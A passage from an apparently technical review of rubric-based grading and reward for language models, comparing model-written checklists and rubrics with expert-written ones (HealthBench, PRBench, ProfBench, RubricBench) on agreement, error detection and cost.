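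Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model family, Qwen2.5, which was used for every role from rubric writer to policy. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports that the method also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. The method worked less well on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On FollowBench, this model scored 51.7 with RLCF and 55.8 with ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations.

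### Direct or candidate-based lists in training

The trained models settle part of the argument between the two ways of writing a checklist. On InFoBench there was nothing between them. On FollowBench, candidate-based lists led by 2.5 points. On IFEval, the direct lists left the policy worse than before training on all four of the benchmark's scores. (The paper prints their average as 76.9, but the four scores average 75.8.)

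Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that candidate-based lists are more detailed and objective, or that they contain more new information for a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The second explanation is plausible, since both answers probably meet an item that only repeats the request. The researchers also caution that IFEval scores varied moderately between training runs, so small differences in those scores may be noise.

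Zhou and Tan found a different order when they tested both approaches, without reference answers, on 100 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. Direct checklists gave the preferred answer the higher score in 75 pairs, and candidate-based ones did so in 70. The gap is too small to show which approach is better, but the result doesn't support the idea that candidate-based checklists are better at everything.

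On RewardBench's harder chat questions, the Skywork reward model picked the preferred answer 89.9% of the time, against 80.7% for the checklists, but the policy trained with Skywork did worse than the one trained with checklists on all three constraint benchmarks. The checklists were only 71.4% accurate on safety questions, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that RLCF is no substitute for safety training.

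### Criteria from better and worse answers

Candidate-based generation relies on the checklist writer to spot what is wrong with the sample answers. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also tell the writer which answer is better. They call this contrastive rubric generation.

GPT-4.1-mini first lists the request's explicit requirements as "hard rules". It then looks for specific reasons why the chosen answer is better than the rejected one and turns each into a general "principle". For a request to describe a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit became a hard rule, and originality and coherence became principles.

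The prompt bans any criterion that mentions a particular fact, name or topic. The model may note that the better answer correctly called Zeus a myth, but this can't appear in the rubric. The ban prevents the problem with the bicarbonate rubric, where one acceptable dose became the only right answer. But the rubric also can't list the safe doses for the judge. Two medical questions could get nearly the same principles, which makes these rubrics more like the generic ones that did worse in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

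A filter then removes unreliable rubrics. A model uses the rubric to predict which of the two answers is better, and the rubric stays in the dataset only if the prediction matches the preference label. This should remove rubrics that favour the worse answer. But a random guess would match the label half the time, and a model that can pick the better answer without the rubric could pass a rubric full of uninformative criteria.

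Some of the preference labels come from reward models rather than people. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues had two reward models rank sampled answers and used the best and worst as the pair. A rubric that passes the filter on these questions matches the reward models' ranking, and may share their bias toward long or heavily formatted answers.

The researchers used the filtered data to fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the request and another to compare two answers using a rubric. The pair, which they call Rubric-RM, averaged 68.5% across their preference benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for Qwen3-8B doing both jobs without this training. Since the training changed both the writer and the judge, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better rubrics.

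A test with larger commercial models isolates the rubric's effect better. A Gemini judge averaged 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini and 64.9% without them. The rubrics raised its accuracy on precise instructions from 13.2% to 42.5% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6% to 79.6%. On chat, the rubric may have led the judge to give less weight to an overall impression that was usually right.

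Liu and colleagues then used Rubric-RM to choose pairs for DPO, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model scored 79.9 on IFEval, 56.1 on Arena-Hard and 38.8 on AlpacaEval, all higher than RLCF's scores. With AlpacaEval's length correction, it scored 50.5, higher than both RLCF and Skywork.

Liu and colleagues' model scored 82.9 on InFoBench, below the 84.1 published for RLCF. But when they tested the released RLCF model themselves, it scored only 81.5, so repeating the evaluation was enough to reverse the order. Most of their other baseline figures come directly from the RLCF paper. The two projects also used different judges and training settings, so the results can't show whether contrastive rubrics are better than candidate-based checklists.

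### The missing expert rubrics

Neither project trained a model on expert-written rubrics for the same prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklists with reward models, general-purpose judges and imitation of a larger model. WildChat has no expert rubrics, so they would have had to commission some.

Liu and colleagues came closer to a comparison with expert rubrics in a medical experiment. They had the model write four answers to each HealthBench question and used Rubric-RM to choose training pairs from them. Training on these pairs raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 for pairs chosen by ArmoRM and 22.7 for pairs chosen by another reward model. Physicians had already written a rubric for every question, but the researchers used those rubrics only for testing. They could have compared the two kinds of rubric by training another copy of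 the model on pairs chosen with the physicians' rubrics. That would have required separate test questions, because a model trained on the physicians' criteria would have an unfair advantage when graded on them.

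## How do experts write rubrics, and how reliable are they?

Liu and colleagues graded their medical model with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and Tkachenko and colleagues used the same rubrics to test model-written ones. Both groups treated the physicians' criteria as the standard. But physicians also overlook things and disagree with each other, so expert-written rubrics can be wrong.

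### Four collections

HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, most of which apply only to that conversation. The rest come from a list of 34 "consensus criteria" on general matters such as emergency referrals. HealthBench applies one of these to a conversation only if enough physicians agree that it fits.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion gets more points than another or link its criteria to medical evidence. The paper promotes a rival method that generates rubrics from clinical guidelines, so its criticism may be biased. Still, a reader who disagrees with a weight in HealthBench can't evaluate the reasoning behind it, because HealthBench doesn't give any.

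Later collections describe more checks. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote questions based on their own work and a rubric for each. They weighted each criterion by choosing one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level's range. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules.

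In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had professionals in science and business justify every criterion in writing. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-qualified people often need more than one attempt to write a good criterion.

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for grading long reports by AI research agents. One person drafted each rubric and revised it with a second person, and a third made the final changes. The paper uses "expert" to mean someone with a strong STEM background who knows the topic reasonably well, so the rubric for a history question may not have been written by a historian.

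| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Health | Finance, law | Physics, chemistry, finance, consulting | Nine broad areas |
| Writers | 262 | 182 | 38 | Three per task |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 | 101 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | About 2,450 | 2,593 |
| Criteria per task | About 10 | 10–30 | 15–60 | 20–43 |
| Hours per task | – | – | 10–20 | About 28 |

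The hours cover more than writing the rubric. The ProfBench figure includes the time spent inventing the task and marking three sample answers, and the ResearchRubrics figure is the project's 2,800 hours divided by its 101 tasks.

### What experts add

Experts know what a good answer needs even when the question doesn't ask for it, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Sharma and colleagues call criteria that cover these unstated needs implicit. When they graded three commercial research agents, implicit criteria and criteria about combining information from several sources made up 45–50% of the failures. The agents did much better on explicit requests. A rubric that covers only explicit requests would therefore mostly test what these agents already do well, and training on it would teach them little.

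Experts also know which mistakes to expect. One PRBench criterion deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code in a case where it is irrelevant. A writer who didn't know which rules people tend to misapply would be unlikely to think of this criterion.

Priorities are harder to infer from a question or a reference answer, because neither shows which parts matter most. In ResearchRubrics, criteria weighted 4 or 5 are requirements without which an answer is inadequate, and those with lower weights are optional extras. The weights make it possible to tell whether a report that scores 60% lacks some polish or something essential.

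Sometimes the right answer is to decline or to ask for more information. One category in PRBench's legal rubrics covers unsafe advice and the limits on practising law without a licence, and another rewards asking for missing facts. A checklist built from the user's demands could easily penalise such answers because they leave the demands unmet.

### How often experts agree on an answer

HealthBench also had 186 of its physicians judge whether answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

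Agreement of 77.5% is worse than it sounds, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The actual rate is only a little over a third of the way from there to perfect agreement. Kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, is roughly 0.36 here.

Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question was ambiguous or left out information. Questions to which medicine has no settled answer caused no more disagreement than others. Clearer questions might therefore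 help, though Borgohain and Mariathas found that ambiguity and missing information explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Experts agreed more in the other collections. In PRBench, kappa between two experts was 0.589 on 101 tasks. Wang and colleagues report 0.912 for ProfBench, using a version of kappa for more than two raters.

The kind of criterion probably explains much of the gap. One ProfBench criterion is whether a report states that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a vaccine fund's credit rating. A reader can check this in the text. Many of HealthBench's consensus criteria instead require the reader to judge what is appropriate. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of wording that leaves the real decision to the judge.

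### Errors that physicians' rubrics miss

Two physicians can agree on every criterion and still give a dangerous answer full marks if no criterion covers the danger. The medical paper *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this using OpenAI o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Another model inserted a single error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into a copy of each answer. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

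The physicians' rubrics often gave both versions the same score. Counting a tie as half a success, the original beat the faulty copy 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with only about two criteria per conversation, the result was close to guessing. Any errors already in the originals can't explain why adding another so often left the score unchanged.

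The rubrics did better on errors that a physician would anticipate, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait. They did badly on wrong doses and thresholds, although the reviewers agreed strongly that such errors matter. The bicarbonate rubric was instead too strict, because it named one dose and penalised other acceptable ones. A rubric with no criterion about the dose accepts all of those doses, but it also accepts an overdose. If the safe and unsafe versions of an answer scored the same, GRPO training would not favour the safe one.

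### Faults in the criteria themselves

Criteria can also be badly written. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five language models look for faults in HealthBench Professional's 1,135 physician-written criteria. A majority of the models considered 55.9% of the criteria too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and judged that 89.1% of conversations lacked a needed criterion. But these percentages are very rough, because the models agreed little about which criteria were at fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of fault.

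A second test in the same paper is more convincing because it didn't depend on the models' opinions of the criteria. Many criteria give full points for meeting "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate items, divided the points equally among them and graded the same answers again. Average scores in the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the answers and the grader. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because answers could now earn partial credit.

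The ranking of six models stayed the same, so the fault may matter little for a leaderboard. But training depends on differences between answers to a single question, which the ranking doesn't measure. If a criterion requires at least one of three warnings, a policy that already gives one gains nothing by adding the others, although the physician may have thought one was enough.

Experts sometimes combine several requirements in one criterion even when told not to. PRBench told its experts to test one thing per criterion, but a sample rubric in the paper has a 10-point criterion that requires four separate steps, so an answer with only three of them gets no points for that criterion.

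Tkachenko and colleagues reviewed many expert-written rubrics before using them as a standard, and left out several entire datasets. They also dropped ProfBench's chemistry tasks because some criteria were vague or hedged, and others were inconsistent about how precise a number had to be. ProfBench's own results only partly support this complaint. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge in the ProfBench paper, scored 70.2 for agreement with the human verdicts in chemistry and 87.3 in physics. But it scored only 71.9 in finance, which Tkachenko and colleagues kept.

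If HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its own rubrics, part of the reason may be that the rubrics list more than a sensible doctor would put in one reply, since adding another desirable item to a list is easy. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports tended to score higher for two of the three agents, though the correlation was modest (about 0.24 to 0.28) and Sharma and colleagues think much of it reflects useful content.

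Weights can be wrong even when every criterion is sound. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential criteria. The "expert panel" that decided what was essential was five characters played by GPT-5.5, so in those ten cases a model disagreed with a human expert and either could have been right.

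### Would another expert write the same rubric?

The kappa figures measure whether experts agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they would choose the same criteria. As a partial test of this, Akyürek and colleagues asked other experts to accept or reject each criterion in PRBench's finished rubrics, and those experts accepted 93.9%. But accepting a sensible criterion is much easier than thinking of it, and judging the listed criteria one by one can't identify any that are missing.

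A better test would have two experts write rubrics for the same question without seeing each other's work. In PRBench, ProfBench and ResearchRubrics, one person wrote each rubric and others revised it. Revision probably improves the rubric, but it doesn't show how different a second expert's rubric would have been.

Some evidence on how much independently written rubrics differ comes from a language model. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate rubrics for each programming task. The three sets were similar in length and, on average, about equally good at telling better code from worse. But the score of a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. Human experts could well differ more, since they don't share the same training.

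Experts who start from a model's draft would presumably write rubrics more like each other's and more like the model's, which would spoil a comparison between human and model writers. ProfBench bans language models from every stage of annotation. Sharma and colleagues also used no model-written criteria, because people who review a draft may anchor on it.

In a test where a model expanded and reworded finished criteria, agreement between the judge and human graders fell from 0.76 to 0.56 for one agent's reports, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The human graders probably worked from the original wording. If so, the model changed what the criteria meant, though the new versions are not necessarily worse.

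All this limits what a comparison with an expert's rubric can show. Suppose a physician writes ten criteria, and a colleague working alone would include six of them. A model-written rubric with a recall of 0.6 then matches the first physician's rubric as well as the colleague's does, so it would be unreasonable to demand much more. Any criteria that only the colleague included would count as hallucinations in the measure used by Zhang and colleagues. The matching also adds some noise, since human annotators and the matching model agreed at a rate of 0.79 on whether a criterion had a counterpart in the expert's list.

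Some models already match experts at applying criteria. In PRBench, GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts (kappa 0.605) was slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.589). Nobody can say how close models are to matching experts at writing criteria until someone measures how much two experts' rubrics overlap.

Even then, a model's rubric could match an expert's poorly and still be good. If the model's rubric includes a safe dose range and the physician's doesn't, the extra criterion lowers the match, even though it would catch an overdose that the physician's rubric would miss.

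## What does each kind of rubric cost?

An expert's rubric can cost more than a thousand times as much as a model's, according to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 20 clinicians and OpenAI's o3 write rubrics for the same 823 medical cases, recorded what each kind cost, and compared how the two kinds ranked the same answers.

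### How the clinicians and the model wrote their rubrics

The answers in this study are medical notes. Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product, turns the conversation during a patient's visit into entries in the patient's record. Each case consists of a transcript, the patient's history and the note as it was before the conversation. Of the 823 cases, 736 came from real visits and the rest were synthetic.

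For each case, a clinician read the transcript and history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria, starting from either a blank page or a starter rubric filled in from the case. A second clinician did the same independently. A typical rubric had five criteria. Every rubric, including o3's, had to include one criterion about covering the whole transcript and one about not repeating what was already in the chart.

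To test a clinician's rubric, a language model used it to score the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 88, 91 and 85 and the worst scored 60, 72 and 64, because 85 is higher than 72. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646 of those, two per case.

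Passing means that a judge can reproduce the clinician's preference, but the preference itself could still be wrong.

o3 got the transcript, the history and the existing note, but none of the sample notes that the clinicians compared. It wrote four to six criteria per case. Its rubrics didn't have to pass the test.

### Minutes and cents

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project over five months. Shah and colleagues divide this by 3,108 accepted rubrics (slightly more than the 3,060 they report elsewhere) and get 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The hours include training, reading the cases, choosing the best and worst notes, and writing the rubrics that failed. Dividing the same hours by the 1,646 rubrics the study used gives 33.5 minutes, or about $56, per rubric.

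o3's 823 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or just under 2 cents each. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), gives the prices behind this figure: $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that o3 reads and $8 per million that it writes. o3 read 2.05 million tokens and wrote 1.23 million, which comes to $13.94. The researchers also assume that o3's hidden reasoning multiplies its output by five. If the 1.23 million tokens don't already include that reasoning, the true cost was about $53, or 6.5 cents per rubric. That is still tiny next to $29.50.

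### Do the two kinds rank notes alike?

Seven versions of Hyperscribe each wrote ten notes per case. The two clinicians' rubrics and o3's rubric each ranked the ten notes, and the researchers measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of notes and checks whether both rankings put the same note ahead:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

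Ten notes make 45 pairs. If two rubrics order 32 pairs the same way and 13 the opposite way, tau is (32 − 13) / 45, or 0.42. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and reversed ones give −1. In this simple form, a pair that either rubric ties counts as neither the same order nor the opposite order, which pulls tau towards 0. Other forms of tau adjust for ties.

| Hyperscribe version | Median score of notes (%) | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and o3 |
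|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by section | 83.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For versions 1 to 4, the clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with o3's. For versions 5 to 7, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as the other clinician's did. Shah and colleagues say this happened because the notes had become so good that scores bunched near the top, which made the notes harder to rank, and because o3's rubrics had become better at ranking notes the way clinicians do.

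### Why the gap closed

About two-thirds of the shift in o3's favour comes from a drop in the clinicians' average agreement with each other, from 0.53 to 0.41. The rest comes from their agreement with o3, which rose from 0.38 to 0.44.

Bunching is a good explanation for the fall. In versions 5 to 7, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, so many notes must have tied. Ties can lower agreement a lot. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings from two halves of the same rubric, and counted a ranking in which every answer tied as zero agreement because it contains no order.

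Shah and colleagues argue that bunching can't be the full explanation, since it should also have lowered the agreement between clinicians and o3. That is reasonable, but the rubrics can't have improved, because only the notes changed between versions. o3 apparently wrote its 823 rubrics only once, and the companion paper lists them as a one-time cost.

The rise may also be noise. Agreement between clinicians and o3 ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 across versions 1 to 4, even though the quality of the notes hardly changed. Agreement was also higher for version 3 than for version 7.

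Unequal testing further complicates the comparison. Nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed the test and were dropped, while all of o3's were kept. This makes o3's result more impressive, because the same filter might have improved its rubrics too. But the test favours rubrics that score a good note far above a bad one, and such a rubric may give every good note almost full marks. It would then be poor at ranking ten good notes, as versions 5 to 7 required. One clinician described sometimes having to find "a distinction without a difference" to get the scores far enough apart. The filter may therefore have lowered the clinicians' agreement with each other once the notes improved.

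Canvas Medical paid for the clinicians' work and employs four of the nine authors. The other five helped evaluate the notes. The company benefits if its product looks better and if cheap rubrics can replace expensive ones. In the paper's favour, it links the largest improvement to newer language models from other companies, not to Canvas Medical's engineering. The researchers also released the cases and rubrics, so others can check the agreement figures.

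The task also suits a model because most of what belongs in a note is in the transcript, and the researchers told o3 to assess only how faithfully the note recorded the visit. A rubric for a question about chest pain, by contrast, needs medical knowledge that the question doesn't contain. Shah and colleagues also point out that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different things.

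The results therefore support only the claim that o3's rubrics were about as good as a second clinician's at ranking notes that were mostly good, and worse when quality varied more. Early training may be closer to the second situation, because a policy's answers are still uneven then.

### A budget for 20,000 prompts

Expert-written rubrics for the about 20,000 questions in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset would cost $590,000, or $29.50 each, and take 5,900 hours, roughly a year's work for three people. Model-written rubrics for the same questions would cost $400 at 2 cents each.

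Other projects had quite different costs. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, spent $111 on rubrics for 50,000 images and another $517 on the reference captions the rubrics were based on. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to produce drawings as code, spent $2,013 on 30,737 prompts, each with an ideal drawing and a rubric written by Claude Opus 4.6. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, an agent explored a software project before writing each rubric, at a median cost of 25 cents.

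Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LexRubric* that they paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 for a reference answer and rubric for one Chinese legal question. Three experts worked on each question, and the 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total.

| Writer and task | Price per prompt | Price for 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image descriptions, including reference captions | $0.013 | $250 |
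| o3, clinical notes | $0.02 | $400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, drawings, including an ideal answer | $0.066 | $1,310 |
| An agent that explores the code, programming tasks | $0.25 | $5,000 |
| One clinician, clinical notes | $29.50 | $590,000 |
| Three legal experts, legal questions, including a reference answer | $177 | $3.5 million |

The model prices differ by a factor of about 20, largely because some writers have to read or produce much more text than others. Even the most expensive model-written rubrics cost less than a hundredth as much as the clinicians'. The legal rubrics are much longer than the clinical ones, with 19 criteria on average, so the last two rows don't show that lawyers are six times as expensive as clinicians.

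### The cost of judging

A judge has to apply the rubric whether an expert or a language model wrote it, so the number of verdicts is the same. One pass takes 2.4 million verdicts if the judge scores each criterion separately, or 320,000 (one per answer) if it scores the whole rubric at once.

The price per verdict depends mainly on the judge and the length of the text. In one training step on medical prompts, Yazdani and colleagues found that the judge read an average of 1,137 tokens and wrote 6 per verdict. At the o3 prices above, 2.4 million such verdicts would cost about $5,600. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) paid about $12 to use Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for a run of 50 training steps, or roughly 95,000 verdicts. At that rate, 2.4 million verdicts would cost about $300.

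Scoring the whole rubric at once is even cheaper. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $0.99 with GPT-4o-mini and $3.47 with DeepSeek-V3.1 for 6,400 answers. At those rates, 320,000 answers would cost about $50 or $174.

| | Model-written rubrics | Expert-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $400 | $590,000 |
| One pass, whole rubric at once | $50–174 | $50–174 |
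| One pass, each criterion separately | $300–5,600 | $300–5,600 |
| Total with separate verdicts | $700–6,000 | $590,300–595,600 |

One pass of judging can thus cost many times more than writing the rubrics when a model writes them, but it adds less than 1% when experts do. Developers pay for the rubrics once and for judging on every pass. After ten passes at the highest price in the table, the total would be $56,400 with model-written rubrics and $646,000 with expert-written ones, which is about 11 times as much, although the expert-written rubrics themselves cost about 1,000 times as much to write.

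Long answers cost even more to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also had two models judge reports by AI research agents, and paid $130.06 for 5,586 verdicts. At that price, 2.4 million verdicts would cost about $56,000.

Judging also takes time. In medical training runs by Yazdani and colleagues, with about 30 criteria per rubric, judging took 1,451 of the 2,274 seconds in a typical step. They reduced this by judging only half the criteria, chosen by estimating which would reveal most about the current answers. The trained policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained the standard way on all the criteria, though their method scored about a point higher when it used them all.

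A smaller judge can save more. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a probe, a small classifier that works from the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe, compared with 24.98 hours with the larger judge. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, against 0.594 for the one trained with the larger judge. Labelling the 500 answers used to train the probe cost about $2.43.

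But a more expensive judge can be better value. Liu and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with five judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge.

### What the price leaves out

o3's two-cent rubrics didn't need reference answers. For many medical questions a model would need one to write a good rubric, and the reference may cost more than the rubric. In *RubiCap*, the reference captions cost nearly five times as much as the rubrics, even though models wrote both. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each reference answer at $100 an hour, 20,000 answers would cost about $333,000, and most of the saving would be gone.

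The $400 also doesn't cover any review. Having a clinician review each rubric for three minutes would add $100,000, or 250 times the cost of writing the rubrics. Some rubrics would then need repairs, and some prompts would be unusable.

Expert-written rubrics need repairs as well. For the legal benchmark, Chen and colleagues had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question, and flagged rubrics that failed to separate the answers or ranked the models in an unexpected order. They then used an AI-assisted process to look for faults and suggest repairs, which legal experts checked. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions that still didn't separate the answers well, leaving 649 in the final benchmark. The $154,000 comes to about $237 for each of these questions, not counting the cost of the repairs. The more thorough procedures behind some benchmarks would be impractical for 20,000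 tasks, which would take at least 200,000 hours at the minimum of 10 hours per task that Wang and colleagues report.

Developers may also want to rewrite the rubrics during training, because they become less useful as the policy improves. A model can do this affordably. *EvoRubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $186 per training run for generating rubrics with GPT-4.1 during training. *RubricEM* (2026), a method for training research agents, generates new rubrics for every batch of 32 questions, which takes 32 model calls in addition to the 256 that score the answers.

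A clinician who takes 17.7 minutes per rubric would need more than nine hours to write the same batch. About 15 clinicians would have to write without a break to keep up with the 38-minute training steps of Yazdani and colleagues.

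## Do model-written rubrics ask for the right things?

A two-cent rubric saves money only if its criteria are right. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to test whether model-written rubrics have the right criteria. It contains 1,147 preference pairs, each with a human-written rubric, so the researchers could change the rubric and keep the judge the same.

### How the benchmark works

The pairs come from three existing collections of human preferences (HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2). General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding 23.9%, reasoning in science and maths 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%.

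Zhang and colleagues thought most pairs in these collections were too easy, so they kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways. In some pairs, the request has several requirements, including unstated ones. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon even if nobody says so. In others, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Others contain reasoning errors that a reader would miss by checking only the final answer.

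Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics from the requests alone. Two of them worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most finished rubrics have four to six yes/no questions. The paper doesn't report how much the two annotators' drafts overlapped.

### Changing only the rubric

The table shows how often each judge picked the answer that people preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

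| Judge | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The human rubrics beat the rubrics the judges wrote by 22 to 28 points. For the five judges that started above 50%, writing their own rubric added less than 5 points.

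DeepSeek-v3.2 gained much more from its own rubrics, but only on some kinds of request:

| Kind of request | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Coding | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Science and maths | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

The largest gains came where DeepSeek had scored far below chance, probably misled by long, polished answers. Any checklist might help with that by directing attention to the content. On science and maths, its own rubrics made no real difference, while the human ones added 33 points. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was smallest on instruction following, where the request includes much of what a good answer needs.

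People also did badly with model-written rubrics, so weak judges can't explain the low scores. Two annotators graded 100 of the pairs and picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Nobody graded these pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics misled the annotators or just failed to help. Misleading them seems more likely, since the right answers came from people's preferences.

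More computation didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Two rounds of refinement moved GPT-4o-mini from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric.

Newer ways of generating rubrics have not done much better. Tkachenko and colleagues tried six on RubricBench, including their own, and accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 59.8%. Their judge scored each answer separately, and they left out pairs with nearly equal scores, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above.

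### Recall, unmatched share and F1

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. Besides rubric recall and the hallucination rate (the share of a model's criteria with no match on the human list, or unmatched share), they calculated F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

where precision is 1 minus the unmatched share.

Suppose a person writes five criteria for the email about the broken boiler and a model writes ten, three of which match three of the person's. Recall is 3/5, or 0.6. The unmatched share is 7/10, so precision is 0.3, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.4. If the model deleted five of its unmatched criteria, precision would double and F1 would rise to 0.6, although the rubric would still match only three of the person's criteria.

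Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures for five published methods of generating rubrics:

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall (%) | Unmatched share (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |

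The F1 figures are slightly lower than those you would get by applying the formula to the averages in the table, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each request and then averaged the results.

CheckEval, the best method, still missed almost half of the human criteria. It may have led because it starts from general criteria written by people. But matching more of the human criteria didn't guarantee better decisions. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, OpenRubric had lower recall than CheckEval but picked the preferred answer more often (57.8% against 53.8%).

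### Rubrics that take the request for granted

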